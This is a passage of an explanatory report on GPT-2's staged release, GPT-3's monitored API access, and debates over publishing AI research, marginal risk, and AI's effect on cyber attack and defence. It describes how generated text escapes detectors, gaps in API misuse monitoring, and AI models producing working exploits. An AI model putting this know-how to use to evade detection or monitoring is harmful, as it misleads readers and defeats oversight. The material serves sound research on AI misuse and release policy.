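Four outside groups received early access to larger versions of GPT-2, either under a non-commercial contract or through a service that generated samples. Cornell University studied how readily people believe false text from a language model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested the model for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

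The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. In an early test, a person picked out the better samples of GPT-2's stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Kreps and McCain then replaced the human editor with a script that discarded obviously faulty text, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

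OpenAI said that the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the largest. But when a developer releases a model in small steps, each step will add little, even if the steps together add a lot. The largest version scored well above the 355-million-parameter version, the best that OpenAI had made public until August.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote propaganda consistent with each ideology. The researchers ran this text through an existing detector, which missed most of it but rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated. They concluded that the detector could still give reasonable grounds to suspect a network of accounts, since even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be a warning sign.

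OpenAI also built its own detector, which recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 by people. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A simpler detector was right 88% of the time about the smallest version and 74% about the largest, when guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI published its better detector to help other researchers, and acknowledged that people could use it to practise avoiding detection.

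Solaiman and colleagues looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the publicity in February, but nobody writing code to do it. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. This is fairly good evidence about amateurs on public forums, but much weaker evidence about governments and skilled criminals. OpenAI considered those groups the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and admitted it could not observe them well, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

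### Why other laboratories had to wait too

Each delay was useful only if nobody else published an equivalent model in the meantime. To rebuild GPT-2, another group needed code, text and computing power. OpenAI's paper described the design, the text came from public web pages, and Shevlane puts the cost of computing at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Many groups had the necessary skills. The 2020 ICML conference accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers had only university authors, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

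Several companies did wait. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, trained its own version and promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that anything else would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but withheld the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. These companies cooperated mostly out of courtesy and concern for their reputations, which would be weak reasons for restraint if a model were worth a lot of money.

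The first serious challenge came in late May from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their researchers, led by Rowan Zellers, had built Grover, a model like GPT-2 that specialised in fake news. They trained it on news articles along with details such as the headline and web address, so a user could enter a headline and a news site's address and get a matching story. In the team's tests, people trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by humans. The team also turned Grover into a detector that recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy.

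Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in withholding such models, because attackers would eventually build better ones and researchers would be unable to counter them. He thought the detector was a good enough defence for the time being. The team nevertheless held back its largest text generator, partly because other researchers worried about what people might do before websites had installed a detector. It published the training code, and Zellers sent the full model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. In September the team released everything, reasoning that similar models were already public.

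OpenAI's results supported only part of this case for openness. Zellers and his colleagues had argued that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself. But Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, did better than one based on a version of GPT-2 of the same size. OpenAI had also published samples from all four versions in May, so others could train detectors without the weights. But samples from the original model do not show what it will produce after an attacker fine-tunes it, so researchers who wanted to prepare for that needed a model they could fine-tune themselves.

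### The student replications and CTRL

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The project took him about 200 hours and around $43,000 of computing time, which Google gave him free. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and he liked the idea of building something that a famous laboratory had declared too dangerous to share. He said that OpenAI's secrecy had made GPT-2 "a myth".

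Clark called Leahy the next day and described the possible misuses in more detail, with examples from Russian disinformation about Crimea. Leahy was still inclined to publish when he spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group working on the safety of future, much more capable AI. Buck told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to make a dangerous system safe, and that the field should get used to giving them that time. Leahy immediately changed his mind and kept his model to himself. The model had turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's, so his decision did more to set an example than to keep a powerful tool from criminals.

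Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were not persuaded by OpenAI's approach. On August 22, two days after OpenAI released its third version of GPT-2 and noted that nobody had yet published a model of the largest size, they put one online. It was the first model with roughly the abilities of the full GPT-2 that anyone could download. The students had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but most of it was wasted, since they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The students said they were testing OpenAI's approach and had shown that an attacker could easily get around it.

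Google had a commercial reason to help. It rents out its own AI chips, which compete with NVIDIA's, and Gokaslan said that papers about models like GPT-2 were good advertising for the chips. He also said the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. OpenAI therefore needed companies that sell computing power to cooperate, as well as other researchers.

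In September Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could control its style with special codes, for example to make it write like a member of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Some researchers had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because it was hard to steer, but that argument did not apply to CTRL. Salesforce said that publishing the model would let other scientists check its results and help defenders prepare. It also argued that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves.

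Salesforce also said that it had asked the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, to review the release. A Partnership staff member told Shevlane that they had given Salesforce a list of questions to consider and had not recommended releasing the model. Shevlane asked to see Salesforce's answers, but the company's researchers said they were confidential. Solaiman and colleagues nonetheless mention CTRL as a case of a company trying a more careful publication process.

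Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months. When OpenAI published the last version in November, it acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August and said it was finishing the process as a test case for future developers. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### Hype, futility and exclusion

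Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. One pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved the best score on a standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles by only 0.8, and wrote sarcastically, "So it's dangerous now." Others were angry that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. Some critics accused OpenAI of fear-mongering to get attention and suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI" (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). The suspicion was understandable, as OpenAI was raising money and moving away from its non-profit structure in 2019.

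Amanda Askell, who also worked on policy at OpenAI, said in the podcast interview that the laboratory was trying to be honest about its reasons so that people who disagreed could at least see how it had decided. But to explain why a new model is dangerous, a laboratory has to say that the model can do something new, and other researchers will hear this as a claim to scientific credit. Crootof accepts that companies may use safety as a pretext for secrecy. She suggests that they describe what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-2, although most outsiders had to take its word for what the largest version could do.

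Other critics thought the delay was pointless. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. The prediction was roughly right about the difficulty, but reproducing the results took longer. OpenAI replied in August that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible". The value of a delay of several months depends on what people did with it. OpenAI and its partners studied detection and the credibility of generated text, but there were few of them. In April 2019 one of Cameron's colleagues warned that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the remaining versions.

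The complaint that OpenAI excluded academics has the best evidence. Apart from the four partner groups, researchers had to wait for each version along with everyone else. Zellers said that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration of a medium-sized version, without the weights and with no way to change how the program chose each word. OpenAI's program picked only from the most likely words, which made its text unusually easy to detect, and the group could not test other methods that an attacker might use. It built its own model, Grover, instead. Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access, so they made their own version and released it to everyone. OpenAI's restrictions on researchers therefore helped to defeat its attempt to keep the model from criminals.

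OpenAI had reasons for choosing so few partners. "Robin" told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with detection but had no idea how someone might use GPT-2 to topple governments in East Africa, so OpenAI also consulted disinformation experts. Solaiman and colleagues add that each contract took a lot of negotiation and that every extra partner made a leak more likely. The worry about leaks was reasonable. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

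OpenAI could also choose who would examine its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford University, proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Such a board could have admitted people like Zellers and Gokaslan, who wanted to study GPT-2 and had the skills to do it.

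### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in May 2020. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI used over 100 times as much computing power to train it as it had used for GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without fine-tuning. To get a translation, for instance, a user could type a short instruction, one or two sample translations, and the word to translate.

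The following month OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an online service, an example of structured access. Customers sent in text and received the model's continuation, and software developers could build this into their own products. The service had started as an internal tool for experimenting with the model. According to Cameron, staff then realised that it might be good enough to sell, and OpenAI had some incentive to make money after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Keeping the weights private suited both the safety plan and the business plan, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each one influenced the decision.

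The service gave OpenAI some control over how GPT-3 was used. Developers needed its approval before they launched a product. Its rules prohibited, among other things, political uses and products that post automatically on social media. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to check, so OpenAI used other software to look for text that might break the rules. In April OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The game's makers added a filter at OpenAI's request, and some players complained that it also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

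The monitoring also missed some misuse, because a service of this kind works best against misuse that is visible in the text. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to run prompts for him. For two weeks he posted self-help articles by GPT-3 almost every day without saying that a machine had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr stopped because he had made his point, and OpenAI had not intervened. Nothing in the articles was objectionable, and OpenAI could not see how he was presenting them.

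Even so, Shevlane argues convincingly that it was a much better tool than staged release. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to guess from the smaller versions what people would do with the larger ones, and could not take back any version it had released. With GPT-3, it could offer the largest version immediately, watch what customers did and change the rules. It could also allow one use of the model and forbid another. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 covered risks that it had hardly discussed in 2019, such as medical diagnosis and sorting people by protected characteristics. GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things too. Shevlane suggests that laboratories pay more attention to risks once they have a way to act on them.

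### Why the control lasted longer

OpenAI's rules depended on the lack of a free alternative, because anyone who could download an equivalent model would have no need to follow them. Students had replicated GPT-2 in about six months with donated computing power, but by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published a model of the same size.

Leahy was among those trying. He had come to believe that researchers needed open models like GPT-3 to learn how to make future systems safe, and he helped lead a volunteer group called EleutherAI. GPT-2 fitted on a single graphics processor, but a model the size of GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took a team of good engineers. Google's free programme could not supply enough computing power, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into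 cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware in return for help testing it, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the order. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size of GPT-3.

Cameron had expected OpenAI's advantage to last a year at best. High training costs reduced the number of laboratories whose cooperation mattered, but each of those laboratories still had to cooperate, because any one of them could have published an equivalent model. Cohere and AI21 Labs, which built similar models, sold access on much the same terms as OpenAI. AI21's terms of use contained links to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake.

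The service protected the model but not the discovery behind it. The GPT-3 paper showed that simply making a familiar design bigger improved it greatly, and other laboratories, including several in China, soon built similar models. Leahy thought nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came from publishing the paper. By damage he mainly meant faster progress towards AI that people could not control. OpenAI had also worried about this. It delayed the paper by some months and, according to Cameron, deliberately made it long and dull.

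### What outside researchers lost

Academics could study GPT-3 much more easily than the unreleased versions of GPT-2. Within about four months, more than 15 universities were using the service, and OpenAI gave some of them free access. Researchers tested GPT-3's mathematics and truthfulness. They also found that it had absorbed prejudice against Muslims. Outside users got it to write much better code than OpenAI's staff had. The service also helped academics by sparing them the need for expensive machines, since few universities could have run a model of that size.

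But they could study it only in the ways OpenAI allowed. "Robin" said in March 2021 that users could not alter the weights, remove parts of the network or inspect the signals inside it as it worked. He thought this mattered less than it seemed, because people who study the inner workings of models still had plenty to learn from small ones. "Frankie", a critic of restraint in Shevlane's interviews, described a student who had to ration her experiments on the largest version because of a monthly quota. The service was also unavailable in China and Russia. OpenAI later relaxed some of the limits. In November 2021 it stopped requiring researchers to get approval, and in December it began letting users fine-tune GPT-3 through the service.

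This was not enough for some researchers. Hugging Face organised BigScience, in which people from many institutions set out to train a large open model. They complained that users of GPT-3 could not see its training data or the copies of the model saved during training, and so could not answer many important questions about bias and how such models learn. As with GPT-2, restricted access gave capable people a reason to build a substitute.

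### Clark's second thoughts

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes at length from a 2024 essay about the GPT-2 decision by Clark, who was by then at Anthropic. Clark still believed that forecasts of misuse come true eventually if they rest on a good understanding of the technology. But he thought that people like him had a poor record of predicting when the harms would arrive and how widespread and severe they would be. He called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

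He had also become more cautious about regulation, although he had been an early supporter of rules for training large models. Governments seldom give up a power once they have it, he argued, so advocates should be very careful about which powers they ask for. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to require licences for AI development or to make it harder to release large open models. He would now pick a few policies that would be useful however AI developed, rather than bet on one detailed prediction. He still supported one such policy from the original GPT-2 announcement, which was for governments to systematically monitor what AI can do and how it affects society.

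This is a sensible lesson to draw from GPT-2, where OpenAI identified possible misuses but found little sign of them in nine months of looking. The delay may still have been justified, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot recall them once they are released.

For GPT-2 itself, the question no longer matters in practice. In June 2024 Willison put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20. He did not say which of the four sizes he meant, and the largest takes far more computing than the smallest. By then, much larger models were free to download.

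## Does publishing AI research help attackers more than defenders?

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan, who helped publish the first full-size copy, replied that software makers often get only about a month's warning, so a delay of many months was hard to justify. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he said they were dangerous and that, as in computer security, the danger was a reason to publish.

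In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers adopted these conclusions without checking whether the conditions behind them hold for AI. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and faster science, so a publication that makes misuse somewhat worse could still be worth it overall.

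### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers little help if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". They exclude from the calculation researchers' common argument that another group will soon publish the same result. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This stops laboratories from all using each other as an excuse, but it is less helpful to a researcher who is sure that nobody else will follow the rule, since holding back then has a downside and delays very little.

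Publishing research helps attackers only if they find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new scientific idea helps very capable groups that had not quite thought of it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but held back the larger models, which hindered amateurs but hardly affected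 governments.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know about the danger a paper describes. A warning is valuable when it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when a technology has a single obvious misuse. The benefit also depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to put into use. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, while other solutions need millions of people to change their equipment or habits.

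Software flaws meet nearly all these conditions. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, because flaws are in constant supply and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Programmers can often write a correction, called a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker privately and publish later. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, gives 90 days as the common deadline.

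Secrecy makes more sense in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems, which are useful, by hand in every building. Research on making viruses more dangerous, like the bird flu experiments of 2011, may help vaccine developers, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. The case for secrecy is even clearer for designs of uranium enrichment centrifuges, because they don't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

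### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 attackers each attempt fraud once a month. Sixty of them already have a certain technique and succeed in 10% of their attempts, for an average of 6 successes a month. The other 40 never succeed without it. A researcher then publishes the technique, and all 100 attackers have it. At the same 10% success rate, they would average 10 successes a month, so publication reduces harm only if it leads to better defences that bring the rate below 6%.

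This threshold depends on how many attackers had the technique before publication. If 90 had it, defenders would have to bring the success rate below 9%, but if only 10 had it, the rate would have to fall below 1%. The threshold also depends on how many of the newcomers can use what they read. If only 20 of the 40 can, there are 80 attackers to stop, and a rate below 7.5% is enough.

Defences also take time, and in the meantime all 100 attackers succeed at the old rate. Without publication there would be 72 successes in a year. The table shows what happens if publication leads to a fix immediately or after six months.

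| Success rate after the fix | Successes in a year, immediate fix | Successes in a year, fix after six months | Longest delay before publication does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 90 | 2.4 months |
| 3% | 36 | 78 | 5.1 months |
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 7.2 months |

If a fix that would have halved the year's harm had it been immediate takes six months, publishing causes more harm that year than not publishing. Over a longer period, a late fix has more time to make up for the harm done before it arrived. Over two years, the fix that lowers the rate to 3% could take ten months and publishing would still do more good than harm.

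Warning defenders first prevents much of the misuse that publication would add. Suppose the 3% fix takes three months. If the researcher publishes immediately, there are 57 successful attacks in the year. If the researcher tells only the defenders and publishes once the fix is in place, there are 45. If the researcher never publishes, there are about 34, because the other 40 attackers never learn the technique. Publishing after the fix therefore reduces misuse, compared with never publishing, only if publicity gets more people to install the fix or helps researchers find the next weakness, and in computer security it often does both.

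*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives three conditions for such a private warning to work: attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before anyone else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was. AI makes all three harder to meet, since many people can now use it to search cheaply for the same flaws.

### Why AI may be harder to patch

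AI often imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, very old and impossible to change with a software update. Warning people to distrust what they hear and read may also make them stop believing things that are true.

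Automatic detection is the usual defense proposed against AI-generated fakes, and Grover's developers gave it as a reason to publish their model. But attackers can also use a detector to discard the fakes it catches. When Grover's developers did this with generated articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was also trained on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch a caller impersonating a chief executive, someone would have to monitor private telephone calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about real people.

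Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that defenders of online platforms learn much from published AI research. Facebook employed many AI researchers and could probably have found the relevant ideas itself. Some governments could also find ideas for attacks themselves, but most potential wrongdoers have much less talent and computing power, and a research community should consider the whole range. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", which they don't estimate, and more often than in computer security. Their examples are mostly about fake text, voices and images, which suits their argument. The argument is weaker for models that find flaws in software, because programmers can patch those flaws in the usual way.

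One recommendation is to judge a whole line of work, since a single paper may look harmless until somebody improves on it. For example, GPT-2 was hard to steer, but the later model CTRL was not. Researchers can also publish only part of their work, such as by releasing defensive tools and sharing the most dangerous details only with specialists. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an experiment on undisclosed software flaws, takes this approach. Its public version includes anonymised results but omits the targets and the instructions for exploiting them, so other researchers can check the statistics but cannot fully repeat the work.

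*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the comparison with computer security. Software companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, and it took years to establish disclosure rules that both sides could trust. AI companies now make similar mistakes, such as writing terms of service that discourage outsiders from testing their products. The argument is convincing for flaws in AI systems, which the developer can often correct, but it does not settle the case of the imitated chief executive, where the AI worked as intended and the weakness was elsewhere.

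Disclosing a vulnerability also does little for defence if nobody works on fixing it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks more than papers on defences. It is reasonable to reward papers on new kinds of attack, since researchers have to understand a threat before they can counter it, but another demonstration of a familiar attack is worth less than a better defence.

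### Marginal risk

Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor, what attackers would have had anyway, became the main issue in the argument over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging such models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to that of existing technology, such as web search and closed models. Their 25 authors include staff at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which had released open models. A complete assessment has six steps:

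1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

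Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A study of biological weapons did not compare what people could learn from a model with what they could find on the internet. A study of spear phishing did not examine how well email services already protect their users. Another calculated how much money a language model would save propagandists on writing, but ignored the probably much larger cost of running fake accounts and getting people to read the results. A study of cyberattacks described the threat only as the creation of malware and did not identify particular attackers.

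Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may be correct but is not enough to show that open models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, such a study cannot show that the risk is low. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases. They rated the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open one. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, but now anyone could use an open model that somebody else had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Some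 of these models could run on a phone, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. The researchers thought it was more realistic to act against the images and against models made specially to produce them.

The low rating for software flaws depended on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since improved so much that this assumption needs revisiting. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents could detect, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. The earlier rating may have been right for the models of early 2024, but it is weak evidence about those of 2026.

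### When small risks add up

A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with, and every release adds to what is already available. If ten models are released in turn and each raises expected harm by 5% over the last, every developer can truthfully say its own model made little difference, but total expected harm has risen by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to comparing each open-weight model with earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones and the standard can only get looser.

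Commenters on a LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, discuss a case with three developers and a probability of 80% for each. If that is each developer's independent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance is still 96%. Each developer could therefore say that it adds only about three percentage points to the risk, although together the three make a disaster almost certain.

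Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, still think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare and there is little data about them, so the total risk is very hard to estimate, while a comparison may be possible. But they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. With that baseline, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones. They remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more people. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had referred to comparisons with competitors' models.

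Weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals knew about a rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

A fixed baseline answers much of the objection. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. It also recommends that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. With a fixed baseline, the tenth model in the example above would count as a 63% increase in risk. But its developer can't decide whether to release it from that figure alone, because if nine similar models are already free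 to download, withholding the tenth prevents only the last small increase. A comparison with current models is therefore useful for judging one developer's decision, and a fixed baseline is useful for judging whether the whole industry is becoming too dangerous. The second judgement requires someone with authority over more than one company.

### Disagreements over facts and over values

Kapoor and colleagues did not try to weigh the risks of openness against its benefits, so people who agree about marginal risk can still disagree about what to release. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that some of these disagreements are about values, since someone who thinks openness is fundamental to science may reject any restriction on principle. But they suspect that most people want both openness and safety, and disagree because their beliefs about the world differ.

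People's views on publishing AI research depend partly on which risks worry them most. One person may worry more about criminals, and another about a few rich companies and countries controlling AI. Their views also depend on whether they think withholding research works. It achieves little if somebody else will release the same thing next month, but it could be valuable if defenders use the time well. Expectations about future systems also affect these views. If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, researchers should practise being careful now, even with harmless models.

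The GPT-2 dispute included all of these. Gokaslan and Cohen doubted that restraint would work. Leahy withheld his copy because of an argument about the future, so evidence about GPT-2's fake news would not have addressed his reason.

Predictions are hard to test when they are made, but some can be checked later. People who said in 2019 that far more capable models might arrive within a decade, for example, were right. Even when people agree on the facts, they may decide differently because their values differ. Two people could agree that publishing a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and would certainly help thousands of researchers in poorer countries, and one might publish it while the other refused. Whittlestone and Ovadya think good institutions could reduce the conflict. For example, if an established body made such decisions by known rules, laboratories would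 find it harder to use safety as an excuse for keeping discoveries to themselves.

### Does AI now favour attack or defence?

Whether restraint in publishing works depends partly on how AI affects attack and defence, and computer security has the best data on this. Even before AI, experts disagreed about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards attackers but have reached no consensus, and suggests looking instead at which way AI shifts the balance. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favour defence because it is good at detection and bad at deception. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts the opposite, arguing that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer obstacles.

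In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers entered AI agents in hacking contests where each team attacks its opponents while defending an identical system. They found no significant difference between attack and defence when defenders had to fix their system and keep it running. This is some evidence against the idea that AI inherently favours attackers. But contests give both sides equal systems and make defenders pay attention, while real organisations vary a great deal in both respects. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that companies benefit from AI defences only if they invest in them. Large technology companies do, but many other organisations are likely to fall behind.

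A larger test began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, to a group of large American organisations so they could search their own and open-source software. Criminals and independent security researchers did not get it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could use only weaker models. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix the ones reported to them.

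Every disclosure also revealed a flaw to attackers, which could have led to more attacks, but Mosk found no sign of an increase. Before the project, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds compared with the Chinese firms, mostly because a smaller share of the flaws was already under attack when the firms announced them. Mosk calls the fall suggestive because the group with access contained only 13 organisations. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms outside China, so the extra disclosures seem to have been mostly of flaws that attackers were not using. This is good news about disclosure, but it does not show that attacks became less common.

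The study also provides little evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview. Attackers could read the disclosures but could not use the model, so the result mainly supports giving defenders a head start. The project had a side effect on independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Part of the decline may have begun before the project.

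Lbath and colleagues studied public records of flaws across the whole software industry. Organisations published 89,749 of these records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same period of 2025, and rated a larger share of the flaws severe. Neither the time needed to fix a flaw nor the time before attackers used it changed noticeably. Defenders may be coping with the extra work, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues say the records cannot show which is right.

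There are signs that fixing flaws has become harder than finding them. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers of other organisations' software, who had fixed 165 of the reported flaws, or 5%. Google's Big Sleep project, which chose its reports more carefully, had 82 of 87 fixed. The two projects differ in other ways too, so the method of reporting may not be the only reason for the gap. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this problem as a queue. In the model, finding more flaws improves security as long as people can fix them as fast as they arrive, but beyond that point the list of known, unfixed flaws keeps growing.

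The head start is also short. Four months after the first organisations received Mythos Preview, a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, was available to everyone. In Anthropic's own comparison, it produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. In one large disclosure programme, the typical fix has taken 96 to 119 days every year since 2016, so four months is enough for many software makers to write a patch but leaves their customers little time to install it. Customers are often slow to install patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, while AI models have turned published patches into working attacks within hours.

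The prospects for defence look worse in biology, although there is less evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the main reason: a cure can take far longer to develop and distribute than a new pathogen takes to spread. It also describes power grids and other critical infrastructure as hard to defend, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the operators have missed. It recommends spreading a technology widely if it helps defenders more, and restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, but a general-purpose model may fit both descriptions.

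## Which researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT, and did the profession follow?

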